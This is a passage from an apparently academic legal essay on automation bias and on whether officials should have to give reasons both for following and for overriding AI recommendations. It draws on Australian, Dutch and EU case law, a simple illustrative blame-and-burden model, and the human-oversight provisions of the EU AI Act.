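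It is hard to prove that an official's mind was closed. Kazim and Tomlinson, writing before any court had applied these principles to automation bias, thought some cases would be simple. If the officer ignored the doctor's letter, the claimant can challenge that omission without mentioning automation bias. A claim that officials depend on a system is much harder to prove. Few officials will admit it, and the best evidence would be data on how often they depart from the recommendation, but the authority may not collect or publish that data. Even a very low override rate is ambiguous, as the Polish figures showed.

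*Lavender* was easier to decide because the minister had written down why he followed his colleague. An adoption duty would produce such evidence in every case, and an official who wrote "I refused the claim because the system recommended it" would come close to admitting that the decision was unlawful. But officials would soon learn to write something about the claimant instead, and the court would again have to work out whether that was the real reason.

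Australian courts have examined more closely what an official must do personally. In July 1994 the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs banned work on a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia for 25 years. A day earlier, a law professor had sent him a report on the site with representations from the public attached. The statute required him to consider both. Some of the people who made representations said theirs concerned matters that Aboriginal tradition kept secret from men, and the minister relied on a summary. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia upheld an order quashing the ban because he had not considered the representations himself. Justice Burchett, in a passage Pasquale quotes, held that a minister "cannot simply rely on an assessment of their worth made by others".

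That sentence, read broadly, would forbid an official from following an AI recommendation without studying the claimant's evidence. Pasquale reads *Tickner* in roughly this way. He accepts that a minister need not read every page of a long submission, but he wants the decision-maker to engage with the core arguments. He thinks an AI system that drafts a ruling is not equivalent to a human clerk, because it predicts words and has no experience of the world they describe.

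The law has since become less strict, at least for human assistants. After the Australian government cancelled the visa of Joseph McQueen, an American, he submitted 213 pages of material to get it back. The minister read a 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons, both written by his department, and signed the draft. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that the minister had acted lawfully. Ministers may rely on a summary if it is accurate and contains the essential content, and they may sign reasons that somebody else drafted if those are their actual reasons. The court attributed the stricter passages in *Tickner* to the wording of the statute in that case.

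It is unclear whether an AI summary would count. The *McQueen* judges relied on the principle that a department's knowledge and expertise are legally the minister's own, but a court might not treat software as part of the department. The same principle makes the department's mistakes the minister's. Applying it to AI summaries would be useful because an official could not excuse an omission by blaming the system.

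McQueen's case also shows that signed reasons can be weak evidence of what the signer considered. The draft stated that the minister had considered McQueen's representations and supporting documents. He had not read them, and the High Court proceeded on the basis that the statement could not be accepted as accurate, but the decision stood. A benefits officer who signs reasons drafted by an AI system could make the same false statement with one click, and few claimants could obtain evidence equivalent to the photograph.

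### Reasons about the case and reasons about the adviser

Suppose two officers refuse similar claims on the system's recommendation. One writes that, according to the physiotherapist, the claimant can walk 200 metres on most days, which is above the legal limit. The other writes that the system was right in 96% of audited refusals. The first officer gives a reason about the claimant's case, whereas the audit figure supports the refusal only by giving a reason to trust the system.

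*Loomis* requires reasons about the case, while Huq's version of the duty of inquiry largely concerns the system that makes the recommendation. Reasons about the case are more useful to the claimant, who can answer them with, for example, another medical report. But they do not necessarily show how the officer reached the decision. An officer who follows a system because it is usually right, and then searches the file for supporting facts, gives a misleading account of the decision, and it would be more honest to cite the system's accuracy rate from an audit.

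The system's overall accuracy might still be a bad reason to follow it. Suppose the audit found that 960 of 1,000 refusals were right, but that only 30 of the 50 involving conditions that come and go were. The system's accuracy for claimants like the one in the example would then be 60%, not 96%. A good reason based on the system's accuracy therefore has to concern its record on similar cases, and the officer has to look at the case to know which cases are similar.

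The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how it can be rational to follow someone without agreeing with them on the merits. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person normally has good grounds to accept an authority if they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directive then replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons it was based on, rather than counting as one more reason to weigh. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, defeat the purpose if they treat the ruling as just another argument and carry on disputing.

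The argument implies that an official with good grounds for trusting a system should not reweigh everything the system has already weighed. Doing so would count some facts twice, as the judge in *Loomis* may have done, and would on average make the decision worse. The comparison has limits, because an AI recommendation is advice and the law leaves the decision to the official. Raz also accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

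Deference of this kind need not amount to the closed mind that English law forbids. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords allowed a ministry to apply a settled policy as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An officer could likewise defer to a system on a defined question while remaining willing to hear why a claimant's case is different.

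Raz's argument depends on knowing that the adviser is better, and an official may not know enough to judge that. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge an expert: the arguments that rival experts offer, how many other experts agree, what qualified people think of the expert, signs of interest or bias, and the expert's track record. Goldman put particular weight on track records, because novices can often check a result that they could not have predicted. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day an astronomer said it would. He also warned that agreement counts for little if the experts are repeating one another. Two AI systems may likewise agree because they were trained on much the same data.

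### A clerk and a minister

A clerk in a benefits office has to approve a weekly payment. The rules give the claimant £120, less 50p for every pound earned above £40. The claimant earned £90, so the reduction should be £25 and the payment £95. The system recommends £75, because it has counted a £40 refund of travel expenses as wages.

Raz's argument supports trusting the software with the arithmetic, since it adds more reliably than a tired clerk. Requiring the clerk to write "I have checked the sum" on every file would waste time, and the sum here is correct for the earnings the system used. A useful reason is about the case, such as "Earnings of £90, from the payslips; the £40 is a refund." To write that, the clerk has to compare one figure with one document. This is roughly what Citron wanted, and where the calculation can be checked this easily, there is little need for Goldman's indirect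 evidence.

Trusting the system's arithmetic does not require the clerk to ignore obvious errors. Raz pointed out that a mistake can be clear without being large. If only one number in a long list has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total must be wrong, and one can see this without adding anything up. Similarly, a recommended payment of £130 must be wrong when the maximum is £120.

An AI system advises a minister to sell a third of the country's gas reserve in October, while prices are high, instead of keeping it for the winter. Every official in the energy department thinks this is too early. The system's forecasts have been better than the department's for years, but nobody there can reconstruct the forecast behind this recommendation.

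If the minister's judgement is worse than the department's, and the department's is worse than the system's, Raz's argument favours accepting the forecast. Goldman's list helps the minister decide whether the system is better at forecasting. The officials' arguments may not help much, since the system usually forecasts better than they do, though one of them might know a fact it lacks. Outside evaluators can give an opinion on the system, and the minister can ask who built it and whether they trade in gas. The track record is the best evidence, but along with hundreds of ordinary weeks it may include only two or three of the severe winters the reserve exists for.

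Few ministers will be able to write a reason based on the facts of the case that improves on the AI adviser's forecast. They can still give a good reason for trusting the adviser, and the recommendation also involves a choice that no forecast can settle.

### When the official cannot assess the advice

There is a serious argument that an adoption duty becomes empty when the system outperforms the official, because the wider the gap, the less the official's explanation can add. A minister who cannot assess a forecast can paraphrase the system's own reasons, which shows only that the minister has read them, or write that the system is usually right, which would apply equally to many other decisions. Both kinds of reason would soon become formulaic. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), described AI systems as opaque, so that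 it is unclear why they produce the results they do. A system's stated reasons may also not be what produced its output, so an official who understands the explanation has not necessarily assessed the recommendation.

The duty could even do harm, because an official who has to defend each decision personally may prefer a worse option that is easier to explain. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that when a system performs substantially better than people at a task, human operators "should be effectively barred from interfering with the machine's outputs", because interference can make the results worse. If they are right, asking operators to explain each decision not to interfere is pointless.

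The objection succeeds against requiring officials to restate the system's analysis. It is weaker against requiring them to explain the parts of the decision they can still judge, and they can usually judge some of it.

Value judgements are the clearest example. Selling gas in October lowers bills now but raises the chance of a shortage in January. Even with a perfect estimate of that chance, the minister would still have to decide how much risk is worth taking and whether poorer households should bear it. Kentucky made the same kind of judgement when it chose a cut-off for its bail recommendations. A minister who follows the advice can be asked to state the trade-off and defend it: "I accept a 3% chance of rationing this winter in return for lower bills now." Voters and Parliament can dispute that choice without understanding the forecast. Zerilli and colleagues would leave matters of judgement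 and empathy to people, so their advice against interference is compatible with this part of the duty.

Officials may also have information that the system lacks. The minister may have learned yesterday, in confidence, that a neighbouring country intends to close a pipeline. The benefits officer has the doctor's letter. An official needs no special expertise to ask whether the system had a particular fact, but answering requires a list of the information it used, which is another reason for Citron's audit trail. A missing fact does not always justify overriding the recommendation, since it may make little difference to the result. If the official can add the fact and run the system again, that will often be wiser than guessing how the recommendation would change.

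An evaluator, if not the minister, can also inspect the system's track record, but the record can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. A system may score well because the test measured agreement with past decisions, including the bad ones. Its record may come from an earlier version. For rare decisions there may be hardly any record, in which case the claim that the system "outperforms every human adviser" is partly an extrapolation from easier questions.

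A workable adoption duty would therefore require different reasons from the clerk and the minister. The clerk should name the inputs and the rule. The minister should state the trade-off, say whether the system lacked any important information, and give the evidence for trusting it on this kind of question. A few sentences are enough if the minister has no missing information to report, accepts the trade-off and can cite the system's good record on similar decisions. Requiring more would only encourage the minister's staff to have the system write the reasons.

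## Requiring reasons both ways: definition, examples and effect on the official's choice

An office that requires reasons for overriding a recommendation can also require reasons for following one, but this may not mean that it treats both choices alike. Suppose the benefits officer must fill in a text box whether refusing or granting the claim. If the office accepts "agree with recommendation" as a reason for refusing and nobody reads it, while a supervisor reads every reason for a grant, the officer still has an incentive to refuse.

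### Five respects in which a duty can be equal

Under a symmetric duty, the reasons for following a recommendation and the reasons for overriding it must be comparable in quality, but they can differ in length and content. A practical test is whether a stranger with the file could check one explanation as easily as the other. Each explanation would have to name the evidence that decided the case and answer the best evidence on the other side. An officer who refuses the claim would have to address the doctor's letter, and one who grants it would have to address the form answers that point to refusal.

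Quality is only one of the respects in which a rule can treat the two choices equally or unequally.

| Respect | Equal if | Unequal if, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Both choices require reasons | The text box opens only when the official changes the recommendation |
| Effort | Both explanations take similar work | The software fills in the reasons for following |
| Standard of quality | A vague explanation fails either way | "Agree" is enough for following, but overriding needs evidence |
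| Readership | The same people read similar shares of both | A supervisor reads the reasons for overriding and no others |
| Consequences | Equally bad mistakes cost the official the same | Only overrides count against staff in performance reviews |

Most real rules are equal in some of these respects and not in others. The Polish rule was unequal in all of them. Nevada's planned procedure had an equal trigger, because every ruling contains reasons, but overriding took more effort and led to an investigation. In New Jersey, judges who order detention must explain why, whatever the tool recommended.

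A general duty to give reasons for decisions also applies equally whether the officer follows or overrides an AI recommendation, even if the legislature passed it without AI in mind. It requires the officer to explain why the claimant lost, but the officer can do that without disclosing that a system recommended refusal. The claimant then gets reasons for the outcome but learns nothing about why the officer followed the system.

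### Reasons in place of a yes or no

As one of several remedies for automation bias, Caputo suggests that agencies could require officials making the highest-stakes decisions to write an affirmative justification whether they accept or reject the AI system's output. Officials could then do neither with a single click. Caputo calls this "proof of work" and compares it to the documentation that administrative law already demands.

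The suggestion is brief and does not specify which decisions count as highest-stakes, how good the reasons must be or who reads them. Some of Caputo's other remedies could supply the readers. Auditors could sample officials' responses to recommendations and look for people who approve them faster than anyone could read the file, because even a thoughtful-looking paragraph is poor evidence of thought if the officer submitted it twenty seconds after opening the claim.

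Caputo is more sceptical of reasons elsewhere in the same article. If courts ask agencies to explain AI-assisted decisions in familiar legal terms, agencies may produce explanations after the fact that have little to do with what drove the output. Caputo would therefore have courts rely mainly on audits of the systems. The two positions are compatible, because an official can honestly explain their own view of a claim without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. But officials can rationalise too, and Caputo concedes that it is difficult to see into their reasoning.

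Another approach is to make it safer for officials to override a recommendation, instead of making it more work to follow one. In *Between the Algorithm's Recommendation and the Individual's Will*, Łaszewska-Hellrigel (2026) imagines a hospital patient with severe respiratory failure who calmly refuses a ventilator. An AI system rates his risk as very high and recommends escalating treatment immediately. Before the hospital had the system, a doctor would have needed a reason to override the patient, but now a doctor who respects his refusal may feel obliged to justify departing from the system's recommendation.

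Łaszewska-Hellrigel proposes "protected deviation", under which professionals explain why they disagree with a system but are not presumed negligent for disagreeing. The record should also contain the patient's reasons, not just the risk score. This mostly equalises the consequences of following and overriding the system. Full equality would be a mistake in the ventilator case. Treating a competent patient against his will is a legal wrong whatever the system recommended, so a doctor who follows the system there needs a far better justification than one who overrides it.

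### Dutch law: check the advice or explain the departure

The Dutch General Administrative Law Act has rules for both following and departing from human advice. Under article 3:50, an authority that departs from advice given under a statutory rule must say so in its decision and explain why. Under article 3:49, an authority that follows advice may simply refer to it, as long as the advice contains reasons and the person affected has access to it. Under article 3:9, if a decision rests on an adviser's investigation of the facts, the authority must also satisfy itself that the adviser investigated carefully.

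An authority therefore has to write reasons if it departs from the advice and check the advice if it follows it. The two duties differ in how much effort they take and what they leave on the file, but both require some work. The Act also deals with the weakness of the English planning rule when applied to software, because it lets an authority rely on its adviser's reasons only if the adviser gave some.

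Dutch courts have made the duty to check more specific. According to *Advies van een deskundige of algoritme?* (van Amerongen and Schuurmans, 2019), the authority must establish that the expert was impartial and sufficiently qualified, that nothing went wrong in preparing the advice and, up to a point, that its content is sound. In disputes over compensation for homes that lose value after a planning change, an authority may normally rely on an independent valuer's report that sets out the facts and reaches an understandable conclusion, unless someone has raised concrete grounds for doubting it. The doctor's letter in the opening example would be such a ground, so a similar rule for AI recommendations would require more from the officer in the cases where following the recommendation is most likely to be a mistake.

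Article 3:9 does not fit software well. The Act defines an adviser as a person or body that has a legal task of advising and does not work under the authority's responsibility. A program that the authority runs itself hardly meets that definition. The courts have reached similar results through the general requirements of careful preparation and sound reasons. In 2017 the Council of State's judicial division required the government to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind software that authorities had to use to calculate nitrogen pollution, so that objectors could dispute that information. The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same approach to computerised house valuations a year later.

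Van Amerongen and Schuurmans note that courts accept human judgments that are hard to check, but doubt that a court would accept an algorithm that was as hard to check. A valuer in a compensation case, for example, may rely on experience and intuition, and two valuers can arrive at very different sums.

The Dutch system for assessing disability claims comes closest to the benefits officer's situation. A doctor at the national benefits agency records what the claimant can do, using a list of abilities and a benchmark for healthy adults. A program compares these entries with the demands of jobs in a database and selects jobs that the claimant might manage. An employment expert then reviews the selection and works out how much the claimant could still earn. Some abilities cannot be expressed in numbers, so the expert has to correct the program's selection by hand.

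Claimants argued that nobody could follow how the program worked. In rulings between 2004 and 2006, the Central Appeals Tribunal accepted the program as a supporting tool but found its first version harder to check than the system it replaced. The tribunal ordered the agency to add a visible warning wherever a selected job might exceed the claimant's abilities. It also held that the expert must always reach an adequately reasoned final judgement.

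The warning gives the expert a specific point to answer. An expert who keeps a job that involves standing for longer than the doctor thought possible can be asked why, and a claimant can see that the question arose. Answering a warning takes less work than writing an essay on every selected job, and it focuses the reasons for following on recommendations that look doubtful. This depends on the program flagging its own doubtful cases, and a system that never processed the doctor's letter would not warn the benefits officer about it.

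Authorities may defend a decision with reasons that are easier to explain than the ones they used, as happens with house valuations for local taxes. Municipal software values a home by comparing it with many recent sales. When an owner goes to court, the municipality usually hires a valuer to write a new report based on three comparable homes, and the parties argue about that report instead of the software's result. Van Amerongen and Schuurmans find this odd, since the municipality presumably chose the software because it was accurate and cheap. A comparison with three homes is easier to explain, but the valuer may have picked them strategically. The practice also removes a reason to improve the software. A symmetric duty could have the same effect in a benefits office if officers followed the system and then searched for a more presentable argument.

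Dutch institutions have also proposed telling people about the algorithm in the decision. *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, a government consultation paper, reports the Council of State's view that a decision should explain which algorithms the authority used, for what purpose and on what data. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights argues that the law already requires this if the authority could not have reached its decision without the algorithm. Such a duty would apply whether or not the official followed the recommendation. The claimant would learn what the system contributed, but not how the official assessed its recommendation.

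### Pfizer: reasons as good as the advice

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. One of them was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people. An official scientific committee had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern.

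Pfizer went to court partly because the Council had departed from the committee's conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance held that institutions may reject their scientific advisers' opinions but must give specific reasons for doing so. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, quotes the court's requirement that the scientific level of those reasons be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. According to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme, the court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, including the claim that the Council had given inadequate reasons.

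Even when an institution follows an opinion, it must first assess how much weight the opinion deserves and check that the reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant. The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a same-day judgment on another of the four antibiotics, adds that experts must give the authority enough reliable information to understand the scientific question and decide "in full knowledge of the facts". The authority must also examine all relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially.

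The court applied this to a document somewhat like an AI recommendation. Denmark had submitted a new study on live rats, and the committee replied that the study brought no new information to the subject. The court held that this reply was not a scientific opinion, partly because the committee had given no reasons that would help the institutions form a view. By analogy, the benefits officer could override a bare "refuse" without an elaborate rebuttal, but could not follow it as if it were a reasoned opinion.

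The "commensurate" standard is harder to apply when a system gives long and sophisticated reasons. The minister with the gas reserve could never match the forecasting system's analysis, so a strict version of the standard would in effect forbid overriding it. In *Pfizer*, the Council relied mainly on material that the committee had analysed, but reached a different conclusion because it was less willing to accept the risk. Setting an acceptable level of risk was the Council's job, and the court remarked that scientists have no democratic mandate to exercise public authority. *Pfizer* therefore suggests that an official could accept everything a system forecasts, override its recommendation and have to explain only the trade-off.

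Commentators disagree about how strict the court was. Segnana describes limited review that left the institutions broad discretion. Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, sees a very strict standard, under which judges tested whether the Council's conclusions followed from its evidence but did not decide the scientific questions themselves. Both readings are plausible because the court examined the reasoning at length and then upheld the ban.

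EU judges have also had to explain why an opinion should be followed. In 2005 the EU's highest court criticised the Court of First Instance over a case about hormone residues in food, according to the legal database Lexploria. The lower court had pointed to a veterinary committee's opinion without explaining why the European Commission had to follow it when other sources disagreed.

### A model of the official's choice

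The following model separates the effect of paperwork from the effect of blame. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that officials choose the option they expect to burden them least.

Let p be the official's own estimate of the probability that the recommendation is wrong. B_F is the blame for wrongly following it, and B_O is the blame for wrongly overriding it. The burden on the official of writing reasons is c_F when following and c_O when overriding.

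An official who follows pays c_F for certain and B_F if the recommendation is wrong, so the expected cost is c_F + p × B_F. An official who overrides pays c_O for certain and B_O if the recommendation was right, which comes to c_O + (1 − p) × B_O. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

p > (B_O + c_O − c_F) / (B_F + B_O)

Suppose that B_F is 2 and B_O is 8. This gap could exist even in an office that punishes both mistakes equally. If the penalty for either is 10, but 80% of wrong grants and only 20% of wrong refusals come to light, the expected blame is 8 for a wrong grant and 2 for a wrong refusal.

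| Rule | c_F | c_O | B_F | B_O | The official overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to give reasons | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Override-only duty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Adoption duty alone | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Equal duties | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Equal duties, with review that raises blame for wrongly following | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Equal duties, with protection for overriding | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

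An override-only duty raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Equal duties bring it back to 0.8, its level with no duty at all, because the official has to write the same amount either way. Equal duties therefore remove only the extra work of overriding. If they have any further effect, it must be because officials consider the decision more carefully or because the blame they face has changed.

Removing the extra burden on overriding can still change decisions. An officer who reads the doctor's letter and becomes 85% sure that the system is wrong will grant the claim under equal duties but refuse it under an override-only duty. The effect is larger where overriding involves more than typing out reasons. Suppose every override, right or wrong, leads to an unpleasant investigation, raising c_O to 2 while c_F stays at 0. The threshold becomes 1, and the officer refuses the claim even when certain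 that the refusal is wrong. In general, officials never override once the extra burden equals the blame for wrongly following, so where that blame is small, a small burden is enough to stop overrides altogether.

The equal duties in the table must also take equal effort to meet. If officials can meet the adoption duty by pasting in a stock sentence, c_F might be 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would be 0.89, almost the same as under an override-only duty.

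### Attention and blame

The formula treats p as fixed, but the officer can change p by reading the file. An officer who knows only that the system is wrong about one time in ten has a p of 0.1 and will follow the recommendation under every rule in the table. Reading the doctor's letter might raise p to 0.85. The officer has a reason to read it if the duty is to answer the best evidence against a refusal, but not if the duty is only to write a sentence of agreement.

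The threshold also affects how closely officers read letters. An officer who needs to be 90% sure before overriding, and has learned that letters seldom make anyone that sure, gains little by reading them. At a threshold of 50%, many more letters could change the decision. Apparent automation bias may therefore be partly a response to the extra work of overriding, and requiring equal paperwork for both choices could reduce it a little, even if the reasons officers give for following recommendations are poor.

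Giving reasons changes the blame an official faces if later evidence can contradict those reasons. Paskalev gives an example from the dispute over a genetically modified potato. The European Food Safety Authority had supported the potato on two grounds: it was very unlikely to spread antibiotic resistance to people, and the antibiotics involved were unimportant in medicine. The World Health Organization then classed those antibiotics as very important. The authority kept its conclusion but argued that either ground would have been enough, which damaged its credibility, and five member states challenged the potato's approval in court. The WHO's report would have been much less embarrassing if the authority had never stated its grounds. An officer who has written that the claimant can walk 200 metres every day is similarly open to blame if an appeal proves otherwise.

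Raising B_F from 2 to 8 would be difficult, though. In the example with a penalty of 10, the office would have to discover 80% of wrong refusals instead of 20%. Even if reviewers caught every mistake in the files they read, they would have to read three-quarters of the refusals that complaints had not already exposed. If they read a quarter, the office would discover 40% of wrong refusals, B_F would be 4, and the threshold would fall only to 0.67. Reviewers could find more wrong refusals in the same number of files by choosing those with warning signs, such as a medical letter that the reasons do not mention.

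Protecting officials who override, as Łaszewska-Hellrigel recommends, reaches the same threshold of 0.5 by reducing B_O to 2. It does so with less reviewing and without frightening officials, but it leaves them with less at stake in being right. An officer with a p of 0.5 faces an expected blame of 1 whichever way they decide, so reading a difficult medical report that would settle the question is not worth 1.5 units of effort. With both kinds of blame at 8, the expected blame is 4 and the report is worth reading. Lower blame also means that paperwork has more effect on the decision. If both kinds are at 2 and only overriding requires reasons, the threshold goes back up to 0.75.

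High blame on both sides also delays decisions, because real officials have options that the model leaves out. They can ask for another medical examination, pass the file to a supervisor or put off dealing with it. An official who expects trouble for any mistake will do these things more often. Some of the extra enquiries will improve decisions, but the claimant waits longer for the money.

The model also leaves out conscience. Many officers would hate to refuse a disabled person wrongly, even if nobody ever found out. That feeling raises B_F without any rule, and officers who feel it strongly will override at a lower threshold than their colleagues. Claimants' chances would then depend partly on which officer handled their file.

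### Unequal harms and too many overrides

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two mistakes do equal harm. Let H_F be the harm to the public from wrongly following and H_O the harm from wrongly overriding. If we ignore the effort of writing reasons, the public is better off with an override when p is above H_O / (H_F + H_O).

Suppose wrongly refusing a disability claim is three times as harmful as wrongly granting one, because the claimant may lose their home while an overpayment only costs money. The officer should then grant a claim marked "refuse" whenever p is above 0.25. Even the rules that produce a threshold of 0.5 would leave too many wrong refusals.

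Equalising the blame can also make decisions worse. When a system recommends that a food inspector visit a restaurant, an unnecessary visit wastes an afternoon, but skipping a necessary one may lead to customers being poisoned. If the second mistake is four times as harmful, the inspector should override only when p is above 0.8. Equal duties with blame of 2 for an unnecessary visit and 8 for a wrongly skipped one would produce that threshold, and a reform that equalised the blame would lead to too many skipped visits. Blame should therefore be proportional to harm, which in many offices means it should be unequal.

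Lower thresholds are also dangerous if officials are worse at judging recommendations than they think. Suppose an official receives 1,000 recommendations, and following a wrong one is as harmful as overriding a right one. The official has no real doubt about 900 of them, of which 18 are wrong. The official puts p, the probability that a recommendation is wrong, at 0.6 for another 60 and at 0.85 for the remaining 40. If these estimates are accurate, 36 of the 60 and 34 of the 40 are wrong. But suppose the official is overconfident about the milder doubts, and only 18 of the 60 are wrong.

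| The official overrides if p is above | Wrong decisions if the doubts are accurate | Wrong decisions if the milder doubts are overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 88 | 70 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 66 |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces wrong decisions in both columns, because it leads the official to act only on strong doubts, which are usually right. Moving on to 0.5 prevents another 12 wrong decisions if the official judges well and causes another 24 if not. Judges had a poor record on overrides in the bail research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which suggests that overconfidence is a real possibility.

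The case for ending the extra burden on overriding is therefore stronger than the case for pushing officials to override more. Benefits officers who have a doctor's letter may make better decisions than judges do in a short bail hearing, but an office should not assume so. Before deciding whether the system or the officers are at fault, it could give a sample of the doubtful files to experienced colleagues who have not seen the recommendation, and compare their decisions with those of both the system and the officers.

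## Human oversight requirements in the EU AI Act and other laws

Lawmakers worried about over-reliance on AI have mostly required human oversight and have seldom required officials to write reasons. The most detailed oversight rules are in the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits are normally high-risk, so the benefits officer's system would be too if the office were in the EU. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it (here, the benefits office).

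### A power to override and no duty to explain

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and stop the system. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation".

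That last power matters because an officer could not act on the doctor's letter if the software offered no way to grant a claim marked "refuse". But paragraph 4 does not address the consequences an officer may face for using the power. An office could provide an override button and have a supervisor question everyone who presses it. The paragraph also addresses only one of the two causes of over-reliance, automation bias. Its remedy is awareness of that bias, which does not help an officer who refuses the claim out of fear and is already aware of the problem.

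Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A log might show that an officer opened a claim at 10:04 and refused it at 10:05, but it would not show why. Six months could also be too short if a disability appeal takes longer to reach a hearing.

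Article 27 requires public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment must describe how the body will carry out human oversight, and the body must send the results to a regulator. An office that planned to investigate every override would arguably have to say so in that description. However, the assessment covers the whole system and requires no information about individual claims.

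| Provision | What it requires | To follow the output in a case | To override it in a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4) | A system that overseers can understand and reject | Nothing | Nothing |
| Article 14(5) | Confirmation of a remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm it | Nothing |
| Article 26(2) and (6) | Competent overseers with authority; logs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Article 26(10) | Limits on police use of biometric searches of recorded material | Some further basis for an adverse decision | Nothing |
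| Article 27 | An assessment before first use | Nothing | Nothing |

These provisions provide a power to override AI recommendations but impose no general duty to give reasons for following or overriding them. Other rules may fill this gap. National rules often require reasons for a refusal, and Article 86 of the Act gives some people a right to an explanation after an adverse decision.

The Act may also lead indirectly to duties to explain only overrides. Article 14(3) lets the provider choose oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to use the system according to the provider's instructions. A provider has a commercial reason to ask for explanations of overrides, since they show where its product fails. Nevada's employment department hoped referees' objections would do the same. Explanations for following recommendations are less useful to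 the provider. If the instructions required officers to explain every override, the office would have to take steps to make them do so, and the rule would be much like Poland's. Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not clearly forbid this. A claimant's lawyer could argue that a heavy enough burden of explanation deprives the officer of any real authority to override, but no court has yet considered the argument.

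### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act is a rare example of a rule that restricts following an AI system's output but not overriding it. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a station with a list of wanted people. The police can ignore a match without any confirmation, but nobody may act on one until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

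The check protects only against false matches, such as when someone looks like a wanted man. It does nothing when the system fails to recognise the wanted man, because there is then no identification to confirm. That may be the right priority when a false match leads to an arrest. It is also close to the reverse of the benefits officer's rule, which makes the adverse outcome the easier one to reach.

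The Act does not require the two people to write reasons. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them, which gives each a personal stake in the answer, but an entry with two names and two ticks would be enough. The value of the second check therefore depends largely on the Act's requirement that they verify the match "separately". Suppose each reviewer alone would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%, and each can now share the blame. The same blurred photograph may mislead both reviewers even if they work apart, so the true figure would probably be between 4% and 20%.

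The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These are the main areas where governments would want to identify people at a distance, so national legislatures could remove much of the check's practical effect.

Article 26(10) sets a second limit on following AI recommendations. It applies when police run a biometric search on material they already have, for example by comparing a still from security footage with a database. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the result. This resembles the Wisconsin rule on risk scores, although much weaker supporting evidence could satisfy the EU's wording. The police must also document each use of the system in the relevant file, whether or not they act on the result.

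### Duties that have not started

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefits decisions and remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons for the postponement were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

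Systems already on the market when the duties start have a grace period, which lasts as long as their design does not change significantly. According to the preamble, this covers every unit of the same type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market or in service before the duties start. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends in August 2030, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A benefits office could therefore install a system in 2029 that its vendor first sold in November 2027, and run it for more than a year before Article 14 applied.

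A weaker duty, on staff training, already applies under Article 4 of the Act. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support staff in developing that knowledge. Claims about whether the Act's oversight rules work are still forecasts, and the best evidence for them comes from other laws and older systems.

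### Data protection: proving that a person decided

EU data protection law gives authorities a reason to document decisions that follow a recommendation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

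Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if a person was genuinely involved in the decision. European data protection authorities, in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, said that this involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

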